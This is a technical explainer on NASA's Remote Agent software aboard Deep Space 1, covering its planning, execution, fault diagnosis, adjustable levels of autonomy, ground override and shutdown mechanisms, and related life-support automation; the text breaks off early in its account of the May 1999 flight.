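# NASA's Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 and adjustable autonomy in spacecraft and life-support control

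## How are spacecraft and habitats normally commanded, and what does adjustable autonomy change?

Adjustable autonomy means designing an automated system so that people can change how much it decides and does by itself while it is running. NASA tried this in the late 1990s on a space probe and on life-support equipment. It launched the probe, Deep Space 1, on 24 October 1998. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, said at the time that the flight was meant to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, so that later science missions could use them with confidence. One of the 12 was Remote Agent, a program for planning the probe's activities, carrying them out and diagnosing faults.

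Remote Agent took command of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, but a timing error stalled it within a day and the operators stopped it. They ran it again on 21 May, and by NASA's account it met the remaining test objectives. In the same years, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston built software that controlled air and water recycling for months at a time. It let a person suspend part of the automation, do a job manually and then return control to the software.

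Both projects departed from normal practice, in which people work out nearly every command beforehand or send it themselves.

### A picture at a set time

A spacecraft is normally commanded by a command sequence, a list of timed low-level commands that its central computer executes as written. To photograph a moon of Jupiter, for example, scientists submit their camera commands, with a time for each, well before the encounter. Other instrument teams submit theirs, as do the engineers who look after power, pointing and radio. A sequencing team sorts all the commands by time, tests and simulates the result, and radios it to the probe, where the central computer stores it. According to NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an introductory course on space flight, one sequence may last for weeks or months of quiet cruising, while a large and complex one for a close flyby may be over in hours.

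The spacecraft clock, an onboard counter, determines when each command runs. NASA's *Chapter 11*, from the same course, reproduces two entries from the sequence for the Cassini probe's Jupiter flyby in late 2000. The first executes a command for both cameras at clock count 1354282800:204, and the second starts an observation with the ultraviolet spectrometer at 1354282800:207. Neither entry includes a moon or a reason for observing it. The cameras operate at the listed count even if a better view becomes available an hour later.

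Before the team sends the file to the spacecraft, it has to check the file against the flight rules, which list ways the spacecraft should not be operated. Many of these rules cover flaws that engineers found during development and never fully fixed. JPL's *FRESH*, the page for a rule-checking program that supports the Europa Clipper mission, gives as typical forms "Do not send command X in condition Y" and a ban on sending one command within a certain number of seconds of another. A rule for the Jupiter picture might forbid turning on the camera while another instrument is drawing a lot of power. A mission can have hundreds to thousands of such rules. The program can dismiss a rule if the command it concerns isn't in the day's load, which often leaves 20 to 50 rules for people, who are better able to judge whether "condition Y" holds that day.

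Controllers on the ground learn what happened from telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends home about its own state. Telemetry includes thousands of measurements, such as switch positions, voltages, temperatures and pressures. Clock counts in the data show when each batch originated. At JPL the controller on duty, called the "Ace", compares the telemetry with a list of expected events. The Ace expects to lose the radio signal when the list shows the probe turning away from Earth to aim its camera, but starts contacting specialists, day or night, if the signal disappears at some other time.

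Controllers can also send commands for immediate execution. NASA considers this riskier because someone in a hurry may pick a file with a similar name or make a typing error, whereas teams debate and simulate a planned sequence for weeks. Some projects forbid typing commands directly to the spacecraft. An abstract in JPL's *Publications* calls timed sequencing "the time-honored paradigm" for robotic missions but adds that the method is under increasing strain.

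### Faults and the signal delay

A sequence works well as long as the spacecraft is in the condition that its authors expected. If a fault develops ten minutes before the picture, the people who could deal with it are a long way off, and the delay is easy to work out. A radio signal travels at the speed of light, *c*, about 299,792 km per second, so over a distance *d* it takes

*t* = *d* / *c*.

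Deep Space 1 was 120 million km from Earth on the day Remote Agent took over, according to Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer (Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). At that distance, a radio signal takes about 6.7 minutes one way and a little over 13 minutes for the round trip. NASA's retrospective page on Remote Agent gives the distance during the experiment as more than 96.5 million km, which means a one-way delay of more than about 5.4 minutes. Mars at its farthest is roughly 400 million km away, or about 22 minutes one way, so a question and its answer take some 44 minutes.

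A correction from the ground takes at least one round-trip signal time, because the data showing a fault must reach Earth before engineers can respond. In practice it takes longer, because engineers need to interpret the data and the large antennas that NASA uses for deep space also have to track other spacecraft. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives an example from Cassini at Saturn, where the round trip was about three hours. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had repressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

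For such cases engineers build fault protection into the flight software, the conventional onboard program that operates the hardware in real time. Fault-protection routines compare measurements with preset limits and respond without waiting for ground controllers. Some require several bad readings in a row, so that a momentary glitch does not set them off. As Morgan describes it, JPL automates a response only where controllers could not feasibly act or could not act in time. In either case, controllers still diagnose the failure and return the spacecraft to normal work.

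The general-purpose response to a fault is safe mode, a minimal, stable state that the spacecraft holds until the ground intervenes. Entering it is called safing. The software switches off nonessential equipment, turns the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps temperatures safe, sets up radio contact through a low-gain antenna and stops the running command sequence, so the scientists lose their picture. Cassini's designers wanted the spacecraft to be able to stay safe for two weeks after a fault, which should give engineers enough time to recover it and restart the sequence.

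This happened to Deep Space 1 on 6 May 1999, shortly before the experiment. While the operators were sending up Remote Agent's files, protective software put the probe into standby, its version of safe mode. Rayman reported that the team had it back in normal cruise by early afternoon the next day. But entering standby had deleted a change to the main software that Remote Agent needed. The operators did not have it reinstalled until 11 May, and nobody yet knew why the probe had entered standby.

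Fault protection is a form of autonomy already accepted on every mission, but its purpose is only to ensure that the spacecraft survives, using responses that engineers wrote in advance. Remote Agent was also meant to keep the mission going. For example, if the camera would not switch off, Remote Agent was supposed to make a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using.

### Why life support is a different problem

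Most commands to a space station's equipment come from Earth, even though the people on board could run it themselves. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007), in *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures*, reported that flight controllers, the ground staff who monitor and command a spacecraft, were sending thousands of commands a year to the life-support systems of the International Space Station. They followed written procedures, and the one for starting up the air-revitalisation system was nineteen pages long. In its first step, the controller clicks through a series of display pages to find the right equipment rack, selects a power switch, presses "Close" and checks that the display now reads "Cl". The controller then clicks through more pages to carry out the next instruction.

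Highly trained controllers also checked the station's flight rules manually. There were thousands of these rules, all in word-processor files. Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz (2010), in *Real-time monitoring of ECLSS flight rules*, used the rule for a dirty smoke detector as an example. Two voltages from the detector yield a percentage that shows how close it is to tripping. If the average over time is between 40% and 50%, the crew must service the detector; if it is above 50%, someone must disable it. Bell and colleagues showed that software could check this rule using live station data.

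A habitat needs more typed commands than a probe, but the harder differences come from having people inside. A probe in safe mode can stop nearly all of its work and wait two weeks for instructions, whereas a habitat has to keep supplying air, even while somebody has part of the air system in pieces. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) therefore required automated life support to maintain at least a minimal service during maintenance.

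Life support also responds slowly and indirectly to changes in its controls. Where plants help feed the crew, somebody has to plan months ahead, since wheat takes 60 to 80 days to grow. Yet danger to the crew can develop within hours. *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001) describes a simplified simulation of a closed habitat. The simulated mission ended once the crew had been badly short of air for more than three hours or of water for more than ten, while the crops could tolerate 120 hours with almost no water. These limits were modelling assumptions, not medical limits. The paper also stresses that the equipment changes over a long mission. Filters clog, and the microbes that clean the water become more or less efficient, so control settings that work well at first become less suitable.

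Most of those months are uneventful. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that in Houston's earlier tests, before the automation, engineers sat at the console in two eight-hour shifts a day, watching data and adjusting settings by hand. A crew on Mars could not spare the people for this. One schedule that Dorais and colleagues considered allowed each crew member an hour a day for all monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. In a 90-day test in Houston, with only a small subset of a Mars base's systems and round-the-clock ground support, the crew of four spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone.

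That is a strong case for automation, but people still have to calibrate the sensors, and the software must not inject carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while someone is working there.

### What people can adjust

Designers usually fix a system's level of autonomy in advance or let the user switch between manual and automatic. Dorais and colleagues, who included developers of both Remote Agent and the Houston software, wanted many levels and the ability to change levels while the system runs. They listed four things that a "level" can refer to: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems the software controls, in what circumstances it may override a person, and how long it runs alone. They illustrated all four with a Mars rover. For command complexity, they noted that "go straight 10 meters" demands much less of the rover than an instruction to find evidence of layering in a rock.

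Their definition also allows another system, or the autonomous system itself, to change the level of autonomy. A rover that refuses a driver's command because it would cause harm counts as more autonomous than one that obeys. Authority can shift away from people as well as back to them, so designers have to decide who may shift it.

"More autonomous" can mean many things, so it is often clearer to specify who or what chooses the goal, chooses the steps to reach it, and carries them out. For the Jupiter picture, scientists choose the goal, the sequencing team and its colleagues choose the steps down to the clock count, and the onboard computer only carries them out. On the station, people did all three. With Remote Agent, the operators supplied goals, and the software chose the steps and carried them out, an arrangement called goal-based commanding.

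The James Webb Space Telescope falls in between. It receives an observation plan made up of high-level activities, and an onboard script turns each activity into commands and checks the telemetry as it goes (Zak and Crawford, 2025, *The JWST Observation Plan Executive*). People still choose what the telescope observes.

Engineers can also automate only the execution of a procedure. Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed a scheme for station procedures in which the user marks each step as manual, automatic or "consent", meaning that the software sends the command once a person has approved it. A controller who set all nineteen pages to automatic would do much less clicking but would give the software very little additional authority over what to do. Discussions of how much to trust automation tend not to distinguish automating execution from letting software decide what to do, though the authority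 to decide is much harder to check in advance.

Adjustable autonomy allows the division of control in any of these arrangements to change during operation, and for one part of the system at a time. An engineer can take over a single sensor for calibration while the software goes on controlling the rest. Dorais and colleagues argued that this makes the software cheaper to build and easier to work with. Much of the effort in building a fully autonomous system goes into situations that will probably never arise, and a system that can hand a problem to a person does not have to handle all of them itself.

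The weak point in this argument is that it relies on a person who may have left the machinery alone for a week and have little idea what state it is in. Schreckenghost and colleagues, who built such systems, conceded that supervisors may lose their awareness of the situation and, for lack of practice, their skill in handling anomalies. This would be a bigger problem on Mars, because when a fault cannot wait 44 minutes for an answer from Earth, a crew member has to take over, probably in the middle of another job.

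## How did Remote Agent turn goals into spacecraft commands?

Remote Agent had only two goals on Deep Space 1. One was to spend an hour a day on optical navigation, which means photographing asteroids with well-known orbits so that the navigation software can calculate the probe's position. The other was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Neither goal specified which asteroids to photograph, when to photograph them or the turn needed to point the camera. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the developers' technical report on the flight (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues), describes how the software worked out these details.

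Remote Agent had three main components. The Planner turned goals into a schedule of activities, the Executive carried out the schedule by issuing commands and checking the results, and Livingstone inferred the state of the hardware and proposed repairs. Each combined a general-purpose reasoning program with a model of how this particular spacecraft behaved. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) set out the design before launch, for spacecraft that would have to run themselves reliably over long periods. A new mission could keep the reasoning programs and replace the models, though the Planner would probably also need new search hints.

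Remote Agent's Planner had flight rules in its model, such as "no pictures while the engine is thrusting," and applied them as it built the schedule. A conventional sequencing team writes its commands first and then checks them against the rules.

### From a goal to a schedule

The mission profile listed the operators' goals and could in principle have covered a whole mission. Operators could edit it by radio. A fourth, smaller component, the Mission Manager, selected the goals for the next planning period, typically several days, and passed them to the Planner. The Executive supplied the starting conditions, including the probe's current state and the health of its devices.

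According to the Planner's model, the hour of navigation required pictures of asteroids. The model had no list of suitable asteroids, so the Planner got them from the navigation software. It then added a task for taking a set of pictures, which required the camera to be ready and the probe to point at the asteroid for as long as the camera was recording. If the probe would be pointing somewhere else beforehand, the Planner added a turn, and the attitude-control software estimated how long the turn would take.

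The Planner arranged all this on parallel timelines, such as one for where the probe was pointing and another for what the engine was doing. A stretch of a timeline could hold an action, like a turn, or a condition, like "camera ready". The model specified how the stretches had to fit together. A stretch of thrusting, for example, had to have engine standby immediately before and after it, and had to fall inside a period of constant pointing. It also used 2,416 watts. For power, the Planner had to make sure that at every time *t*

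*p*₁(*t*) + *p*₂(*t*) + … + *p*ₙ(*t*) ≤ *P*(*t*),

where each *p* is the predicted peak power of an activity under way at that time and *P* is the solar-panel output that the operations team had forecast. When the sum came out too high, an instrument might have to go off for a while, and "instrument off" then became one more thing to schedule. This is why the developers had the Planner choose activities and allot time and power in a single search. Classical planning systems handled these as two separate stages.

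The Planner searched by trial and error, starting with an incomplete plan and adding one decision at a time. When no choice would satisfy the rules, it undid the most recent decision and tried another option. If that decision had no options left, it went back to the one before. Computer scientists call this chronological backtracking.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows where the method wastes effort. Suppose the first window for pictures opens in 90 minutes, the engine takes 30 minutes to start, and the turn from the engine's thrust direction to the first asteroid takes 70 minutes. The Planner first puts an engine run before the window. That can't work, because starting the engine and making the turn already take 100 minutes. In symbols, with *s* for the start-up time, *d* for the turn and *w* for the time until the window, there is no room for a run whenever

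*s* + *d* > *w*.

But suppose the Planner has made five unrelated decisions about the rest of the day before it gets to the turn. Chronological backtracking first tries alternatives to those five, in many combinations. It goes back and moves the engine run only after all of them fail.

Bernard and colleagues call this behaviour "thrashing" and report a real planning problem that depended on these same three quantities. Testers had assumed that turns would last 20 minutes at most, but some could take over an hour. The developers also had to compress a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the idle time that had let the Planner meet its requirements without backtracking. In most of the late problems, the Planner worked as designed but couldn't find a plan within its time limit. The main defence against this was heuristics, built-in rules of thumb about which option to try first, and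 the developers eventually redesigned the two-day scenario to avoid the worst combinations.

The plans were small, with 15 to 25 activities for the Executive to carry out and 50 to 80 stretches of timeline altogether, linked by 90 to 134 constraints. Even so, each took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. The Planner scheduled its own next planning session as an activity so that a new plan would be ready when the old one ran out.

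Plans could also give a range of times for an activity. A Remote Agent task could start a little late or take a little longer without disrupting later activities, whereas the Cassini camera command described earlier was tied to a single clock count.

### From a schedule to the camera

A planned task such as "take optical navigation images" was still too abstract for the hardware, so the Executive broke it down into commands while the plan was running. It sent the flight software commands for a number of snapshots, one at a time, and checked throughout that the camera stayed on.

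The Executive did this checking because it treated a goal as a state that had to hold for a given length of time. For example, a goal might be for the camera to be on from one time to another. If the camera went off partway through, the Executive had to get it back on. A conventional sequence might instead contain the command "camera on" at the first time and "camera off" at the second, and it would carry on even if the camera lost power in between.

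To do this, a task placed a lock on the property it needed, in this case "camera power: on". The Executive kept the inferred state of each device in a database. If that state changed and broke a lock, the Executive interrupted the tasks that relied on the property and tried to restore it, using its own recovery procedure or one from Livingstone. A plan could also set a deadline for restoring it.

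The Executive's procedures could list several ways to reach the same state. To reach a given thrust level, for example, the steps depended on what the engine was doing. If the engine was in standby, the Executive made sure a power unit was on, commanded the thrust level, waited for confirmation and then changed the attitude-control mode. If the engine was already thrusting, the Executive sent one command to change the level. In any other condition, the procedure reported failure.

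Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent was not different in kind from conventional fault protection or attitude control, which also issue commands according to the spacecraft's current state. This is a fair description of the Executive, but it is less convincing for the Planner, whose output depended on a long search through possible schedules. They also concede that nobody yet had methods for characterising Remote Agent's expected behaviour in new situations.

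### Working out what is broken

To keep the camera on, the Executive needed reliable information about whether it was on, which Livingstone provided. A single sensor reading of "off" was not enough, because sensors fail too.

Livingstone received a copy of each command the Executive sent and predicted what the sensors should then show. Other software first reduced the measurements to rough categories, so that a current of 0.3 amps became "not zero". Livingstone's model, which was equally rough, listed each type of component's possible modes, healthy and failed, and what followed from each. A switch could be on, off, "popped" on or off, stuck on or off, or in an unknown mode. The sensor that reported the switch's position could be working, stuck at "on" or "off", or in an unknown mode.

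The central rule was that a combination of modes, one for each component, could describe the spacecraft only if it was consistent with all the sensor readings. Suppose the Executive commands the camera's power switch on and the position sensor reads "off". Suppose also that another sensor measures the current to the camera alone. (This is a simplification, since the real model had three current sensors for 12 switches.) Four of the possible explanations are:

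| Explanation | Predicted position reading | Predicted current |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, both sensors working | On | Not zero |
| Switch stuck off, both sensors working | Off | Zero |
| Switch on, position sensor stuck at "off" | Off | Not zero |
| Switch stuck off, current sensor faulty | Off | Could be anything |

The reading of "off" means that something has failed. If the current is zero, a stuck switch explains both readings with a single failure. If current is flowing, the simplest explanation is that the switch did turn on and its position sensor is broken. A stuck switch and a faulty current sensor would also fit, but that requires two failures. If, for illustration, each part had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of two particular parts both failing would be one in a million. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of failures that fitted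 the readings, so with current flowing it would diagnose a broken position sensor, and the pictures could go ahead.

Such a table for the whole spacecraft would be too large to write out. The 12 switches and their 12 position sensors alone allow 28¹², or about 2 × 10¹⁷, combinations. Livingstone checked the most likely combinations first and recorded any contradictions. For example, once it found that "switch on" and "position sensor working" could not both be true, it could skip every other combination containing both.

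Livingstone could also detect failures that engineers had not thought of. Its "unknown" mode made no predictions and was therefore consistent with any reading, so Livingstone could use it when no listed mode fitted. Bernard and colleagues describe the search as sound and complete, but only with respect to the model, so the guarantee was of little use if the model was wrong about the hardware. After the flight, the developers improved Livingstone so that it tracked several likely states at once and reconsidered past commands and possible failures when new readings ruled those states out.

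For repairs, Livingstone used the same model and search to find the state with the lowest penalty that would satisfy the Executive's request and that the hardware could reach from its present condition. It gave the Executive the first step towards that state, checked the result and supplied further steps if necessary.

### Repairing a fault or replanning around it

Remote Agent had two ways of dealing with a fault. The first was a repair loop, in which the Executive and Livingstone tried to fix the problem while keeping the current plan. The developers tested this loop by simulating several faults. In one, a device stopped communicating over the spacecraft's data bus, and the remedy was to reset its connection. In another, a thruster valve was stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's attitude that one of a particular pair of valves had failed, but not which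 one. Switching to a different attitude-control mode would work around either failure.

If the plan had enough spare time, the interrupted task could then finish normally. But repairs could have side effects. The motors that swivelled the ion engine and those that turned the solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. Restarting the board might fix a communication fault in the engine's motors, but the computer would temporarily lose control of the solar panels. Remote Agent therefore had to account for everything else the plan required at that moment when choosing a repair.

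If Remote Agent had no repairs left to try, it had to replan. The developers tested this with a camera switch stuck on. At the end of the picture-taking window, the plan called for turning the camera off, but the sensors showed it was still on. The Executive and Livingstone tried repeatedly to turn it off until Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck. The Executive then ended the task as a failure, discarded the rest of the plan and put the probe into a standby mode.

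This standby was Remote Agent's own, and the flight software did not treat it as a fault, unlike the protective standby that Deep Space 1 had entered on 6 May. During standby, the Executive gave the Planner the spacecraft's current state, including the stuck switch, and the Mission Manager supplied the goals. The Planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The Executive then exited standby and began executing the plan.

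The fault in the camera switch was simulated. The developers couldn't count on something breaking during the experiment, so they fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project decided that Remote Agent should not turn the camera off after each use, because of worries about the effect on the camera's temperature. The developers therefore left the simulated fault in place for the whole two-day scenario, so that Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. Remote Agent's model included commands for the switch, but the real switch never received them. The scenario tested diagnosis and replanning, but not switching the camera's power.

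Replanning was also slow. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce, so the probe could spend an hour or more in standby, several times the 13-minute round trip of a radio signal. Controllers would rarely have had an answer ready, because they would first have needed to diagnose the fault, write a new sequence and validate it. Bernard and colleagues count all of that work in the time saved by replanning on board. They accept that the Planner was unsuitable when a response was needed within seconds or a few minutes. For critical phases of a mission, they recommend using the Executive and Livingstone on board, with scripts that the Planner might help engineers prepare in advance.

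### What Remote Agent used and what it controlled

Remote Agent ran on the probe's main computer alongside the flight software, at a priority just below the conventional sequencer's. It used about 20% of the processor's time when only the Executive and Livingstone were running and 45% when the Planner was also running. Memory use averaged 20 megabytes and peaked at 32, according to the report's summary figures. Remote Agent was allocated 32 megabytes, and the developers had measured a peak of about 29 in ground testing.

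Remote Agent's telemetry averaged 10 bits per second, or roughly 108 kilobytes a day. This was enough to notify the ground as the Executive carried out each activity, and to report Livingstone's diagnosis of each device and the Planner's progress. The drawback was that many messages made sense only if earlier ones had arrived.

Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, the navigation software, attitude control and several power switches through the flight software, which kept real-time control of the hardware. When the Executive commanded a turn, for example, the attitude-control software carried it out. The developers also restricted which turns the Planner could request. The solar panels had to stay facing the Sun, and for the experiment the probe could point either its main antenna at Earth or its camera at an asteroid.

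The flight software kept control of everything else, including the probe's fault protection, which would shut Remote Agent down if it took too long to resolve a fault. Livingstone's model covered some equipment that Remote Agent didn't command, such as additional switches and devices on the data bus. If one of these failed in a way outside the experiment's scope, Livingstone could request that the experiment end.

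Extending Remote Agent to command every subsystem might have been harder than Bernard and colleagues expected. They maintain that nothing in the architecture prevented it, and they expected the effort to grow only in proportion to the number of parts. But in their own project, separate teams had written the models for the Planner, the Executive and Livingstone, so an engineer who wanted to know how Remote Agent would operate the camera had to talk to three people. Even the two simple-sounding goals were hard to put into a form the software could use. The developers called writing the mission profile a "black art", and only one or two of them could do it.

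## How could ground operators change or end Remote Agent's authority?

Goals were only one way to command Remote Agent. Operators could also send up a finished plan, or a list of timed commands much like a conventional sequence, and a single command would disable the software altogether. The developers wanted to show that a mission could use Remote Agent without accepting full autonomy from the start. Bernard and colleagues set out six levels, which differ mainly in how much of the planning people do on the ground:

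| Level | People on the ground | Onboard Planner | Onboard Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare real-time commands | Not used | Not used; commands go straight to the flight software |
| 2 | Prepare a command sequence | Not used | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | Prepare a plan and send it up as a script | Not used | Runs the plan |
| 4 | Prepare a plan and send it up as goals | Checks the plan and passes it on | Runs the plan |
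| 5 | Prepare a plan but leave some goals without details | Completes the plan | Runs the plan |
| 6 | Define goals | Prepares the plan | Runs the plan |

The developers designed the experiment to begin at level 3, so that the Deep Space 1 team could gain confidence in the software, and then to move to level 6.

### The same pictures at levels 2, 3 and 6

Suppose the operators want pictures of an asteroid for navigation. At level 2, people choose the asteroid, calculate the turn and write a timed command for each step, from turning the probe to taking the last picture. The Executive sends each command at its listed time. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, describe this as equivalent to traditional sequencing, with the ground in complete control. They expected operators to use it early in a mission and to fall back on it if Remote Agent's higher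 functions failed. (They were writing before the launch, about a fuller design than the one that flew.)

At level 3, people still choose the asteroid and arrange the activities, perhaps with a copy of the Planner on the ground, and they can check the whole plan before sending it. The plan contains tasks rather than timed commands, so the Executive works out the commands as it goes and can repair faults with Livingstone's help. But it can't get a new plan from the onboard Planner. If every repair fails, it puts the probe into Remote Agent's standby mode. In the full design, it then looks for another plan from the ground that fits the current time, and waits if there isn't one.

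At level 6, the operators ask only for an hour of navigation a day, and the Planner works out the rest and replans if a repair fails. The operators may not know beforehand which asteroid the camera will photograph at a given time.

The Executive does much the same job at level 3 and above. A mission that never went beyond level 3 would rely on the ground for its plans but keep the repair loop, so it would still have considerable autonomy.

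### Moving between levels

Levels 4 to 6 differ in how much detail operators put into the mission profile, so a single profile could mix them. Pell and colleagues give the example of a profile that specifies the checks after launch and some critical observations in detail, but contains little for the cruise beyond an instruction to stop every third day for four hours of navigation pictures. Remote Agent had no single switch for all six levels. A separate setting determined whether the Executive got its next plan from the Planner, from files sent up by the ground, or from neither, in which case the probe stayed in standby.

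Handing planning over to the software was easier than taking it back. Operators could end their last plan with a command to change the setting, and the Planner's first plan would then follow without a break. Taking planning back required the spacecraft to go through standby, because a plan made on the ground had to start from the spacecraft's actual state, and operators could not predict exactly what that would be partway through a flexible plan. They could let the current plan run out before standby, or abort it and lose whatever the spacecraft was doing.

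This uncertainty also affected smaller interventions. Operators of a conventional probe know where a new command will fall in the sequence, but a command to Remote Agent might arrive during a turn, a repair or a planning session. Pell and colleagues considered forcing the spacecraft into a known state first, which would interrupt useful work, or holding the command until the right situation arose, which might never happen if something broke. They saw less risk in giving the software information to use when it next needed it, but this gave operators less control.

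### Editing goals and correcting a diagnosis

Operators could change Remote Agent's behavior less directly by editing its goals in flight. Suppose NASA reschedules a radio session with the probe a week in advance. The operators write a new goal with the earliest and latest times for the session, check it against a copy of the mission profile on the ground and send it up in a file. They then send a short message telling the Mission Manager to read the file. The current plan continues, and the new goal takes effect the next time the Planner makes a plan. If the change can't wait, the operators have to abort the current plan and make the Planner start again. This would have been a slow way to move a radio session, because planning took a long time on Deep Space 1.

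The ground check could show that a goal was consistent with the rest of the profile, but not that the Planner would be able to schedule it. If the Planner couldn't achieve every goal, it was to drop or postpone those with the lowest priority, and Remote Agent would then ask ground operators what to do about them.

Operators could also override Livingstone's diagnosis. Once Livingstone had classed a device as failed, only a message from the ground could return it to use. Even if engineers got a stuck switch working with their own commands, Remote Agent would keep planning around it until it received that message. Operators could also use this type of message to mark a working device as unusable. If a data recorder showed signs of wear, for example, they could keep it out of routine use and save it for one important observation.

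### Low-level commands through the Executive

Operators could take more direct control by sending the Executive a file of low-level commands. One way was to schedule the file as an activity in the plan. Pell and colleagues give the example of a partly opened solar panel that engineers want to jar loose with a fast turn that the rules would normally forbid. The Planner could reserve a time for the file but had no information about the commands in it, so the operators would have to make sure that the turn did not coincide with a picture that required the probe to hold still.

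The other way was to have the Executive run the file at once. This avoided the delay of replanning, but the commands then ran alongside everything else on the spacecraft, and no software checked them for conflicts. Pell and colleagues make the operators fully responsible for the consequences. I think this is the weakest part of the design, because it relies on operators knowing what the spacecraft is doing when the commands arrive, and they know least about that when the software is making the detailed decisions.

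### Shutting Remote Agent down

Shutting Remote Agent down was much simpler. Every message between it and the flight software passed through the Remote Agent Experiment Manager, a part of the flight software that had been on board since launch. The manager handled three commands. "Start" unpacked Remote Agent's compressed file into memory and ran it, "stop" ended a run normally, and "abort" killed the program if the manager detected something abnormal. Between runs, the manager discarded any message meant for Remote Agent, so the other flight software could work the same way whether or not Remote Agent was running.

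According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the manager ended a run by first cutting off communication between Remote Agent and the flight software, and then stopping Remote Agent itself. Remote Agent therefore could not send more commands to the hardware, even if the program was slow to stop. They say this tight control was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

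Either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. If the ground had to intervene, Remote Agent could go on issuing commands for at least one round-trip signal time after something went wrong. Controllers had no communication with the probe while it was photographing asteroids, so only onboard software could end the run during those periods.

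Shutting Remote Agent down would not have reversed the commands it had already sent. If the Executive had started the ion engine, the engine would presumably have kept thrusting until the flight software or the ground turned it off.

### Which software responded first

Remote Agent and fault protection could respond to the same fault in conflicting ways. The developers set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of fault protection so that Remote Agent would act first. If the fault persisted and reached the higher threshold, fault protection would terminate Remote Agent and deal with the fault itself.

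Bernard and colleagues don't give the thresholds, but invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a pointing error grows at a steady rate *r*, Remote Agent responds when the error reaches *a*, and fault protection responds at a larger error *f*. Remote Agent then has a time of

*t* = (*f* − *a*) / *r*

to stop the error from reaching *f*. If *a* is 1 degree, *f* is 1.5 degrees and the error grows by 0.1 degrees a minute, Remote Agent has five minutes. If the error grows by 1 degree a minute, it has only 30 seconds, and fault protection might end the run just before a repair took effect. For an experiment this was a sensible trade, since an unnecessary shutdown would cost some test time, while an unresolved fault could cost the spacecraft.

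The thresholds did not help with problems that fault protection did not monitor. If Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan while the hardware remained healthy, people would have to notice and decide what to do.

### The harms that remained

The disable command did not depend on Remote Agent's reasoning, so a bad plan or a wrong diagnosis could not block it. This mattered all the more because Remote Agent had not gone through the full testing that flight software normally requires. Bernard and colleagues call it flight software with the usual risks of flight software. But Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, who worked in a separate software-engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center, point out in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that as an experiment it did not have to meet the same testing standards.

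Nayak and colleagues reasoned that, with the disable command available, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or downlink, or by issuing improper commands.

Remote Agent shared a processor with the software that was supposed to shut it down, so overusing the computer might have kept the disable command from working. The project gave Remote Agent a quarter of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory, limited its share of the processor's time and ran it at a low priority. Its telemetry normally used a tiny share of the downlink's roughly 4,000 bits per second, but a malfunction might have produced far more. To test these cases, the developers had Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up each resource. They did this on the most realistic test beds, which had flight computers and some spare flight hardware.

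Improper commands were harder to guard against, because a valid command can still be wrong at a particular moment. Each spacecraft subsystem's engineers reviewed the commands Remote Agent had issued in ground runs of the planned scenarios, and other software checked those commands against the flight rules. These reviews covered the expected course of the experiment, including the simulated faults. But a real fault at an awkward time could have led to a plan that no engineer had read. The developers had tested many such variations, mostly on less realistic simulators.

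The project had a stronger safeguard for some commands, such as those for the camera's power switch: it blocked them from reaching the hardware. If an improper command got through and caused a fault, fault protection could still respond if it could detect the fault.

### What the operators used in flight

The first run was planned for level 3. It would have lasted 12 hours and followed a plan made on the ground, with no onboard planning and no use of the ion engine. It would also have included a short script to operate a switch through the Executive and demonstrate low-level commanding. But recovering from the unexplained standby of 6 May used up about a week, and the project then took back another week of the experiment's time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With only one week left, the project agreed to skip the 12-hour run, and Remote Agent began at level 6.

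Bernard and colleagues regard this decision as strong evidence that the project was confident in Remote Agent. It is some evidence, but the project was also short of time and wanted to save as much of it as possible for the more important two-day test.

Both runs in May included onboard planning, and so used level 6. On 18 May, the operators also used the Executive's low-level commands to investigate the stalled plan before they ended the run, which was an unplanned test of those commands. Bernard and colleagues do not describe any use of levels 4 and 5 in flight.

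The evidence for the other controls is less clear. Bernard and colleagues report that the flight met 100% of its objectives, which included executing a plan made on the ground, changing goals from the ground and updating Livingstone's estimate of the spacecraft's state. However, their account of the two runs describes none of these three. In the original six-day scenario, the ground would correct Livingstone after the simulated camera fault ended by reporting that the switch was working again. In the two-day version the fault never ended, so there was no repaired switch to report. The developers had used the 12-hour and six-day scenarios for all their integration and testing until March 1999, so they had practised all three controls on the ground.

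## What went wrong in flight in May 1999, and how did the operators respond?

The Deep Space 1 project had set aside three weeks for Remote Agent, starting on 10 May 1999, so that the team could retry if something went wrong. The standby of 6 May and preparations for July's asteroid encounter left the team only the middle week. On 15 May Rayman said that one possible cause of the standby under investigation was a lost transmission. NASA's antenna network had lost it just before the standby, while sending Remote Agent's files. Such interruptions happened occasionally, but engineers had never linked one to a spacecraft problem.

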